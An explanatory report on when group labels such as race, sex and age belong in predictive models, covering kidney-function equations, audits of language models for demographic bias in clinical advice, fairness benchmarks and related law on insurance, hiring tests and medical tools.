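Adding the labels cuts wrong predictions from 50 to 24, so a developer who looks only at the total will keep them. But all 24 errors fall on young women, for whom the model without labels was always right. In this example, being young or being female predicts illness on its own, but being both predicts health. A model that only adds points cannot represent that pattern.

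Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a test to catch such cases, which they call fair use. For every group, predictions made with the group's own label must be at least as accurate as

- predictions from a model trained without labels
- predictions the same model would make if the group's members gave a different label

Members of a group that fails either comparison would do better to withhold their group label or lie about it. The researchers argue that people who disclose personal information, such as their HIV status, should get better predictions in return. The test requires training only one additional model, one without group labels.

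The researchers tried this on six clinical datasets, mostly with age and sex as labels. With the standard method, logistic regression with a term for each label, at least one group failed in four of the six datasets when accuracy was measured by error rate. In a model for sleep apnoea, labels lowered the overall error from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent but raised it from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent among women over 60. Some of the failures may be due to chance. At the 10 per cent significance level the researchers used, a comparison across six groups produces at least one false alarm nearly half the time unless they correct for the number of groups. Some groups were also tiny. The apnoea data included only 48 women under 30, and the researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing.

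They also examined a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with kidney failure, using sex and race as labels. The labels improved accuracy overall but reduced it for Black men and for men whose race was neither Black nor White. Men in the latter group would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported any other race.

The labels lowered the error rate for Black women by 3.5 percentage points, so they pass the comparison with the model without labels. But the model with labels was still wrong for this group 55.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A label can therefore pass this test for a group even when the model is not fit to use on that group.

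If a group fails the test, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving it the predictions of the model without group labels. A hospital that did this would still have to ask for each patient's race to know which model to use.

The race coefficient in the kidney equation does poorly on this test. In CKD-EPI's validation data, the 2009 and 2021 equations were about equally accurate for Black participants, so there is no sign that they gained from the use of their label. The other participants did gain, because including race kept Black participants' higher creatinine from distorting everyone else's estimates.

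The fair-use test assumes that people want accurate predictions. Kidney patients and their families sometimes have reason to want a particular answer instead. A Black woman who hopes to give a kidney to her brother is more likely to qualify as a donor under the old equation, and he is more likely to qualify for a transplant under the new one.

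## How do language models use group membership now?

The 2021 kidney equation has three inputs, and the formula shows what each one does. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed list of inputs. It takes in text, and a group label can appear anywhere in it, so a developer can't delete the label the way they could delete the race column from a table of patients. For example, a user may write that she is a woman, or imply it by mentioning her menopause or her first name.

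Were and colleagues advise developers to include race in a health model only when it can make the model fairer and its role in the data is clear. That advice depends on someone choosing the model's variables, but no one chose them for a language model, which learned from a vast amount of text that includes both the old medical formulas and the new ones.

Researchers also can't check all of a chatbot's answers against a single outcome. They could compare every eGFR with a measured GFR, but a chatbot does tasks as different as drafting job applications and suggesting treatments for a rash. They therefore usually change the group label in a prompt, leave the rest of the text alone, and see whether the answer changes. They have to repeat each prompt because the same text can produce different answers. This test shows whether a label affects the answer, but not whether it should.

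### Discarded formulas in the training text

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude by asking each model nine questions, five times each. Every model gave some answers that the reviewing doctors classed as debunked race-based medicine. When asked how to calculate eGFR, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, although the question didn't mention it and an American task force had dropped it two years earlier. Models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question was about a Black patient. All four models described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and White people.

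The study counts these answers as one kind of failure, but they need different corrections. The claim about skin is false. GPT-4's statement that normal lung values are 10 to 15 per cent lower in Black people agrees with the older race-specific norms, but the answer omitted the dispute over whether the lower average reflects harm.

*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) measures how much a stated race changed models' estimates of GFR. The researchers had three models estimate GFR for simulated patients, then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to the answers. The implied race coefficient was 1.153 for GPT-4, almost exactly the 2009 equation's 1.159. It was 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is closer to the 1.212 of the older MDRD equation. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are out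 of date. But the method would work on any model, and it expresses the effect of an undeclared input as a number that people can compare with measurements.

### The same patient with a different label

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger test. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

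Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as having a high income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled as having a low or middle income.

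These shifts differ greatly in size. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases and 23 labels. Across all models, labelling a patient as Black, homeless, Native American or transgender raised the share of cases rated urgent by less than two percentage points. All nine models showed significant differences on mental health, but only two did on urgency.

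The shift by income is the hardest to defend. If anything, a patient who cannot afford to come back has more to gain from a scan today. To check whether the shift is justified, a hospital could compare how often scans find something treatable in richer and poorer patients with the same symptoms. If the rates are equal, income is no reason to scan one group and not the other.

Housing is different because a doctor cannot send a homeless patient with pneumonia home to rest. Some of the extra hospital admissions that models recommend for homeless patients may therefore be right. Testing this requires comparing outcomes for homeless and housed patients whom doctors discharge in the same condition.

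The ratio alone doesn't prove that the mental health shift is unjustified, because a small difference in risk can produce a very large difference in recommendations. Suppose an assessment is worthwhile when the chance of finding a disorder is above 10 per cent. If that chance is 6 per cent for unlabelled patients with a certain complaint and 12 per cent for labelled ones, a doctor should assess all of the labelled patients and none of the others. Omar and colleagues found no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for differences as large as those they saw, which is good evidence that the differences are unjustified. Stronger evidence would come from clinics that assess everyone with a given complaint, whatever their label, and record how many in each group have a disorder.

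The models may also have treated the label as relevant because it was included. People who write up cases tend to include what they think matters, so a note that a man with a sprained ankle is gay may suggest that his sexuality has something to do with the visit. Researchers could check this by adding a plainly irrelevant detail, such as left-handedness, and seeing whether it also changes the recommendations.

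The earlier version scored bias as the absolute difference between results for a labelled group and results for the same cases without a label. By that measure, a model is biased if it recommends a pregnancy test for a patient with stomach pain only after learning that the patient is a woman. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that special prompts reduced bias in 67 per cent of GPT-4o's cases. How much of an improvement this is depends on how many of the differences removed were mistakes.

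### Results from newer models

Tests of newer models have found smaller effects of race, though on different tasks. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compares how accurately models diagnose patients of different races, which is more informative than counting changed answers. Across three models, 108 such comparisons using text alone produced four significant differences: three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none for GPT-5. At the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about five, so these four are no evidence of a difference.

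*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* pairs the same dental X-rays with different descriptions of the patient. When the description stated the patient's race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for White ones, by 0.013 to 0.017 points. If the scale moves in whole points, that is about one extra point for every 60 to 80 X-rays. The difference is too small to matter to most patients, but there is no dental reason for it.

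Models make a larger error when they choose the patient's group themselves. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 imaginary cases of 18 diseases. Compared with American statistics, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 by a median of 31 per cent.

Such an error could distort diagnoses. Suppose Black people make up 13 per cent of a population and 30 per cent of those with a disease, which makes them 2.9 times as likely as others to have it. If 60 per cent of the patients a model invents with that disease are Black, the implied figure is 10 times. A model that relied on the same association when diagnosing would overestimate the chance of disease in Black patients and underestimate it in everyone else. The study does not show that models do this, because writing a typical case is a different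 task from diagnosing a real patient.

### Knowing when groups differ

A model that ignored group labels would pass most fairness benchmarks for language models. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 such benchmarks and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They built a benchmark that also includes questions where the groups should be treated differently. It has 16,000 multiple-choice questions on eight topics, and each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them alike.

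For each topic, the groups differ in 1,000 questions and do not differ in the other 1,000. One legal question concerns a shop that bans headwear and asks which item it may refuse to let a job applicant wear. The right answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because American employers must make reasonable allowance for religion. Let A be the number of questions of the first kind for which the model picks the right group, and F the number of questions of the second kind for which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

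difference awareness = A / 1000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

The two measures resemble sensitivity and precision. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A model that picks a group only 200 times, always correctly, scores 0.2 on the first and 1 on the second. Random guessing scores a third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 on their benchmark. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored nearly perfectly on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on this one. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

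The researchers then added prompts that other teams had designed to reduce bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, because the prompts in effect tell models to treat groups equally. One states that the law forbids taking any protected characteristic into account. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

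Half of the topics concern facts, such as employment statistics, and half concern values. One value question is whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and the benchmark counts "yes" as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action would get a low score even if they knew all the relevant facts. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise people to use only the topics whose values they share. They also left out medical reasons for treating groups differently, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model would handle group differences in blood tests.

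Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, ran the benchmark on newer models. They asked every question in 22 formats that differed only in details such as whether the options were labeled with letters or numbers. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the formats for three of the topics.

| | GPT-5.5, difference awareness | GPT-5.5, contextual awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.6, difference awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.6, contextual awareness |
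|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who works in which jobs | 0.85–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.50–0.75 |
| American law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Which assumption is more harmful | 0.14–0.40 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.89–0.99 |

GPT-5.5 makes opposite mistakes on different topics. On questions about jobs, judging by its scores, it names an overrepresented group in roughly three quarters of the cases where no group is overrepresented. On questions about harmful assumptions, it almost never picks a group wrongly but misses most of what the benchmark counts as real differences. A general instruction to pay more or less attention to groups could not fix both mistakes.

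Tang and colleagues report that format accounts for most of the variance in scores, but they calculated the variance separately for each model and topic, so the only other source was randomness between repeated runs. The ranges are more informative, because a score that can be 0.14 or 0.40 depending on punctuation is a poor basis for ranking models. As an alternative, the researchers had two copies of a model discuss a question, gave one of them a demographic identity, and counted how often each gave way to the other. Each model showed its own pattern, which was stable across benchmarks.

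Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can recognise differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment before answering it. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and topic.

However, the models often used little judgment in the first step. The right answer was "different" for half of the questions on each topic, but Llama-3 8B chose "different" for at least 98.9 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97 per cent of the questions on affirmative action and 11 per cent of those on cultural appropriation. A model that is told to expect a difference will find more of the real differences, even if it cannot tell when to expect one. On two of the four topics, giving the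 models deliberately wrong answers to the first step made little difference to their final answers. The researchers also limited answers to a single token, so the models could not reason in writing.

Training can also help. *DART* (2026) describes a method that raised a small Llama model's accuracy on such questions from 39.0 to 68.8 per cent. It also reports that a model can get better at choosing the right answer while its explanations become more harmful, so the method includes a step to find and repair those explanations.

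### What developers test

Public evidence from developers is more limited. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent commercial releases often report only one measure of bias, accuracy on the BBQ benchmark. Its questions describe two people from different groups and are designed to elicit stereotyped answers. When Desai and colleagues ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, the BBQ ranking agreed more closely with rankings for reasoning than with those for bias. A high BBQ score may therefore mainly reflect accurate reading comprehension.

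OpenAI has also tested whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) separates fairness towards the user from fairness towards people the user asks about, such as job applicants. It argues that fairness towards the user matters more for chatbots than earlier research assumed, because people may use chatbots to write their own CVs more often than to screen other people's, and because the usage rules prohibit some ways of using chatbots to judge third parties.

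Names matter because ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations, even after the user has forgotten mentioning it. Researchers tested the effect by changing the name and comparing the responses. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first response might have led the user to write something else. The responses varied statistically with the name, which shows that the name had an effect but not that the effect was harmful. Different career advice may do harm, while a different choice of example in a story does not.

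### A question about a blood result

Suppose a 50-year-old woman tells a chatbot her age and sex, adds that her parents came from Ghana, and asks whether a creatinine of 1.2 is normal.

Her sex should change the answer, because a creatinine of 1.2 is normal for a man but high for a woman. The 2021 equation gives her an eGFR of 55, compared with 74 for a man of her age with the same creatinine. The chatbot should tell her that her kidney function may be reduced and that she needs a repeat test, because a low eGFR counts as chronic kidney disease only if it lasts three months.

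Her parents' origin should not change the estimate. If a model treated "Ghana" as "Black" and applied the 2009 equation, it would put her eGFR at 61, just above the limit of 60, and its answer might be that she need not worry. But the equation's coefficient for Black patients came from studies of Black Americans, and the equation worked better without it in Ivory Coast, Ghana's neighbour. If she grew up in America and resembles the people in those studies, the estimate of 55 may be somewhat too low. In that case she should ask for a cystatin C test, which doesn't require anyone to decide her group.

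Her ancestry would matter for a different blood test. If she asked about a neutrophil count of 1,300, the chatbot should mention that many healthy people of West African descent have counts that low because they are Duffy-null, and suggest that her doctor check her Duffy blood type. It should not just tell her that the count is normal for her, since she may not be Duffy-null. The same count in a woman whose parents came from Poland would be a stronger reason to look for an illness or a drug reaction.

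Unlike an equation, a chatbot can also ask for more information. If her creatinine was 0.8 a year ago, her eGFR has fallen from about 90 to 55 and she should see a doctor soon. If it has been 1.2 for ten years and she lifts weights, there is much less cause for concern. If she had given only a first name, the chatbot should not have guessed her sex from it, because a wrong guess would have changed the estimate by 19. It could have asked, or given both figures and explained why they differ.

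An auditor could rerun this conversation with "man" in place of "woman", or with "Poland" in place of "Ghana". The answer about creatinine should change with the sex but not with the country, and the answer about the neutrophil count should change with the country. An audit that counts every changed answer as bias would penalise a model for answering correctly.

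## Which tests from clinical measurement can AI developers apply, and where do they fail?

Kidney and laboratory specialists have worked out ways of deciding whether a group label belongs in a judgment. Developers can turn them into seven tests:

1. Name the quantity and its purpose. Write down what the system judges, in what unit, and which action depends on it. Jones and colleagues make the same demand when they warn laboratories not to confuse a reference interval with a decision limit.
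2. Compare the output with a reference measurement. For each group, calculate the bias and the share of estimates within a fixed margin of the true value, as Yan and colleagues do for GFR.
3. Count the people whom a common standard misjudges. Following Lahti, apply the shared threshold and find the share of each group that lands on the wrong side. Ignore whether the group averages differ significantly.
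4. Require a reason for the difference. Harris and Boyd looked for one in physiology, and Ichihara and Boyd checked whether the difference survived adjustment for habits such as smoking.
5. Look for a measurable cause. Add it to the model and see whether the label still improves the predictions, as Hsu and colleagues did with muscle, ancestry and cystatin C.
6. Repeat the comparison among the people the system will serve, as Rocha and colleagues did in Brazil.
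7. Trace the decisions. Count who crosses each threshold when the label goes in or out, and what they gain or lose, as Diao and Coots did with their colleagues.

### An example with a true value

Suppose a website for adults uses a model to estimate visitors' ages from photographs, and asks for identity documents if the estimate is below 21. The purpose is to keep out children without bothering too many adults. Birth certificates give the true ages. The developer is considering whether to give the model each visitor's sex as an input.

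In a trial, the errors have a standard deviation of 3 years in both sexes. Estimates for men are right on average, and estimates for women are 1 year too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the common threshold has these effects:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds admitted without documents | 9% | 5% |
| 23-year-olds asked for documents | 25% | 37% |

Adding a year to every woman's estimate would remove the gap. But suppose the gap comes from a photo filter that makes faces look 2.5 years younger, and that 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men use it. With the added year, women without the filter would get estimates 1.5 years too high, so the site would admit more 17-year-old girls who don't use the filter. Men with the filter would still get estimates 2 years too low. Software that detects the filter and adjusts for it would correct everyone's estimates. In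 a country where men use filters as often as women, adding a year for women would create a gap.

Real causes are seldom this simple, but looking for them can help even when some are missed. A model of hospital deaths described by Were and colleagues made better predictions for Black patients when researchers added information such as income, education and language.

The last test takes the most work because other people find new uses for an estimate. Adibi and Sadatsafavi list seven kinds of decision that can depend on which lung function equation is used, including decisions about drug treatment, commercial driving jobs, and priority for a lung transplant. A developer who knows only the intended use will miss most of these decisions.

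### Limits set in advance

Laboratories decide how much error they will accept before they test a method, which AI developers seldom do. The European federation of clinical laboratories held a conference in Milan in 2014 to agree on how to set such limits. Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues (2015) give the result in *Defining analytical performance specifications*. The three "Milan models" set the limit by

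- the effect of errors on patients' outcomes
- the natural variation of the substance within and between people
- what the best available methods can achieve

The usual formulas for the model that uses natural variation are

random error ≤ 0.5 × variation within a person

bias ≤ 0.25 × √(variation within a person² + variation between people²)

Creatinine in men varies by about 5 per cent within a person and 13 per cent between people, so a test's random error should not exceed 2.5 per cent and its bias should not exceed 3.5 per cent.

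A creatinine error of 3.5 per cent changes the eGFR by about 4 per cent. The 2021 equation's differential bias of 7.6 is 10 per cent of a true GFR of 76. These figures measure different things, since the first is based on a limit for an instrument's bias and the second is a gap between groups. Still, it is odd that laboratories have a numerical limit for instrument bias while the kidney task force asked only for "acceptable" performance.

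The website could set its limit by deciding how much outcomes may differ. If the shares of 17-year-old boys and girls it admits may differ by at most 2 percentage points, the average errors for the two sexes may differ by at most 0.4 years. That limit also determines how large the trial must be. With 100 people of each sex, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is 0.8 years, so an audit could find "no significant difference" when the true gap exceeds the limit, and even a measured gap of zero would not rule that out. With 1,000 of each, the margin is 0.26 years, so a measured gap near zero would show that the true gap is within the limit.

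Under the international standard ISO 15189, medical laboratories must also estimate the uncertainty of their measurements and tell users who ask. Equations that estimate a value from those measurements get less scrutiny. If 87 per cent of estimates are within 30 per cent of the measured value, and the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a patient with an eGFR of 58 may have a true GFR anywhere from about 40 to 85, but the report usually gives only the 58. A lender's or recruiter's score normally comes without a range too, and it is hard to say what true quantity such a range would describe.

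### When nothing plays the part of measured GFR

Banks have no equivalent of a clinical tracer test that would measure a loan applicant's creditworthiness directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) call such a quantity an unobservable theoretical construct, which people can only infer from observations and assumptions. They argue that many of the harms people call unfair come from a mismatch between the construct and the proxy developers chose for it. One of their examples is the algorithm that used the cost of care to measure the need for care.

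Repayment is the obvious stand-in for creditworthiness, but a bank sees it only for the loans it made. The interest rate the bank charges also affects repayment, because the same borrower is more likely to default at 20 per cent than at 8 per cent. If the bank has charged one group more, its records will make that group look less creditworthy, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to those records and still reflect the effect of the higher rates.

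Jacobs and Wallach use a set of weaker checks from the social sciences instead of one reference measurement. A score is reliable if the same person gets about the same result when nothing relevant has changed. It is valid if it measures what it should, and they divide validity into seven kinds. For example, convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that it does not pick up something else, such as whether the applicant has rich parents. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the score. Someone refused a loan because of a low score may end up without a car and then without a job, which makes them less able to repay, as the score predicted.

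None of these checks can settle a dispute the way measured GFR can. Two credit scores may agree because they share an error, just as two creatinine equations will both underestimate a bodybuilder's kidney function. Jacobs and Wallach add that fairness is a contested construct, so people who argue over a fairness statistic may disagree about what they are trying to measure.

Wallach and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They distinguish four levels: a broad concept with many meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition (such as benchmarks or rater instructions), and the resulting measurements. They object that AI researchers often go straight from the broad concept to a benchmark. Nobody can then tell whether two researchers with different results disagree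 about the model or about the meaning of a word such as "stereotyping".

Several of the seven tests can be applied even when there is no true value to compare against. A developer can still state the purpose, repeat the test in another population and count the people for whom the decision changes. But the number of people misjudged and any comparison of error rates between groups depend on how a correct judgment is defined.

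### Insurance prices by sex

Insurers are better placed than banks because they directly predict what they need to know, the cost of claims. They can check whether premiums match costs for each sex. For annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until death, sex does well on most of the tests. Women live longer than men in nearly every country, and the difference is large enough to affect the price.

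The Court of Justice of the European Union ended insurance pricing based on sex in its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment (case C-236/09). Directive 2004/113/EC had barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but Article 5(2) let member states keep the differences if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court declared this exemption invalid from 21 December 2012 because an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's goal of equal treatment, not because it found the statistics wrong.

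The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had come closer to clinical reasoning. She argued that people's work, diet, smoking and sport affect how long they live, and that insurers used sex because it was easier to record. Requiring a measurable cause in this way works well for car insurance, where a device in the car can record distance and speed. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment let insurers charge more for powerful engines even if more men drive such cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. The requirement is harder to meet for annuities, since no known set of habits explains the whole difference in lifespan between men and women.

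Suppose an annuity pays €10,000 a year, and male buyers live another 18 years on average and female buyers 21. Ignoring interest, the insurer pays an average of €180,000 to each man and €210,000 to each woman. If equal numbers of men and women buy, the common price is €195,000, so each man pays €15,000 more than the average man receives. If half of the men then don't buy, the price rises to €200,000. An insurer can calculate these figures accurately, but a reader who thinks insurance should spread such costs across everyone will still accept the common price.

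### Job tests scored within racial groups

In the 1980s the US Employment Service applied partitioning to the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a test it used to refer people to employers. It converted scores to percentiles within racial groups, so a Black applicant at the 70th percentile had done better than 70 per cent of Black applicants.

An invented example shows why experts disagreed about within-group scoring. On an employer's test, Black applicants score on average one standard deviation lower than White applicants. Within each group, scores correlate at 0.3 with job performance, and the same score predicts the same performance for both groups. The employer takes everyone who scores above the White average or, under within-group scoring, everyone who scores above their own group's average. The comparison here is limited to applicants whose job performance would equal that of the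 average White applicant.

| | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Common scoring | 50% | 17% |
| Within-group scoring | 50% | 54% |

Common scoring satisfies sufficiency, but it rejects most of these capable Black applicants because the test predicts performance weakly and the groups differ much more on the test than on the job. Within-group scoring nearly satisfies separation, but a Black and a White applicant with the same percentile then differ in expected performance by 0.3 standard deviations.

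A National Academies committee studying the GATB recommended that score adjustments continue, possibly as within-group percentiles, for both technical and social reasons. Gottfredson replied in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that valid, unbiased tests will often select unequal shares of each group when job-related skills differ, and that the case for adjustment only seems scientific. The arithmetic supports each side by its own criterion. It also assumes that job performance is known, but studies of such tests usually rely on supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate Black workers, a test can look equally predictive for both groups and still be unfair to one.

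Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to change applicants' scores on job tests, or to apply different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), quoted in Wisconsin Attorney General, *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264*, 1992). So a neurologist could still use a race-based norm for a memory test decades after an employer had to stop using one for a job test. The same section of the U.S. Code (1995) lets employers act on the results of professionally developed ability tests, provided they don't use the tests to discriminate.

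Some specialists read the ban narrowly. According to the course notes in Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, it covers adjustments made afterwards solely to equalise results, while an employer may consider group membership if doing so makes the test more accurate and does not reduce the number of people selected from a disadvantaged group. The provision contains no exception for accuracy, so a developer who relied on this reading would take a considerable risk. The ban does not stop anyone from counting results by group, and employers have reason to do so because the 1991 Act also codified their liability for tests that exclude one group more than another and are not necessary for the job.

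### Dialect in content moderation

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a post offensive if it was in African American English. The models had learned from human raters, who called fewer of these posts offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a post was probably in. Knowing the dialect helped the raters choose the right comparison, just as knowing a patient's sex helps a doctor read a haemoglobin result.

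The right answer for any one post is less clear, because "abusive" could mean that the post contains a word from a list, that its writer meant to demean someone, or that its usual readers would feel demeaned. If a model removes a friendly post from one Black user to another because it contains a reclaimed slur, the model is correct under the first definition and wrong under the other two. A platform that has not chosen a definition cannot determine how many posts its model misjudges, or whether the model misjudges more posts in one dialect.

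Suppose that 1 per cent of posts in each of two dialects are abusive, and that a platform's model finds 80 per cent of them. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless posts in the first dialect and 4 per cent in the second. Out of 100,000 posts in each, it removes 1,980 harmless ones in the first and 3,960 in the second. Raising the threshold for the second dialect might halve its false flags but lower the share of abuse found to 65 per cent. Another 150 abusive posts would then stay up, and many of their targets would probably speak the same dialect. The separate threshold would therefore protect some speakers from having harmless posts removed but expose others to more abuse.

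Replacing group membership with a measurable cause is more promising for detecting abusive posts than for lending. Whom a post addresses, how that person replies and whether they know the writer all help to distinguish banter from abuse in any dialect. A model that uses this context has less need to infer the writer's group.

### The law on medical tools and on audits

American hospitals and clinics that take federal money must not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper charts as well as software. This rule is section 92.210 of the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). Since May 2025 it has also required providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age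 or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

The 2021 kidney equation belongs on a hospital's list because it uses age and sex, but being listed does not make a tool unlawful. An algorithm that predicts costs without using race could stay off the list even if it harms Black patients more than any listed equation, though the general ban would still apply to it. A chatbot is harder to classify because it has no fixed inputs. The National Law Review notes that billing, scheduling and staffing tools fall outside the rule when they are unrelated to clinical decisions.

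The rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list Section 92.210 among the provisions struck down. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections the court left in place.

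A month later the department narrowed its use of a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. HHS had also used Title VI against disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally harm one group more. In July 2026 it ended that liability, in line with a Department of Justice (2025) rule, though it will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out that private individuals have been unable to bring such claims under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so people harmed this way now have effectively no recourse under that law. HHS also deleted a provision that had let funded programmes give special consideration to race to reach groups they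 served poorly.

An audit that finds a racial gap is therefore no longer enough to establish a violation of Title VI. It is less clear whether such a gap could establish a violation of Section 1557. LeadingAge describes the change as limited to Title VI, and Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* counts Section 1557 among the later laws built on the disparate impact model. But section 92.210 forbids providers to "discriminate" and does not specify whether an unintended gap counts.

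A law based only on intent may also discourage the use of race to correct a model. If a hospital's model underestimates Black patients' risk, adding race to correct it is a deliberate use of race. The hospital may therefore face less legal risk if it leaves race out and accepts worse predictions.

In Europe, developers often have trouble even getting the labels for an audit, because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so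 developers should check the current wording.

The 2024 exception is better suited to auditing a model than to running one that uses group membership. A hospital's supplier could use ethnicity data to find that its model underestimates one group's risk, but would then have to delete the data. The supplier would need another legal basis to ask each new patient for their ethnicity and use the answer in the model.
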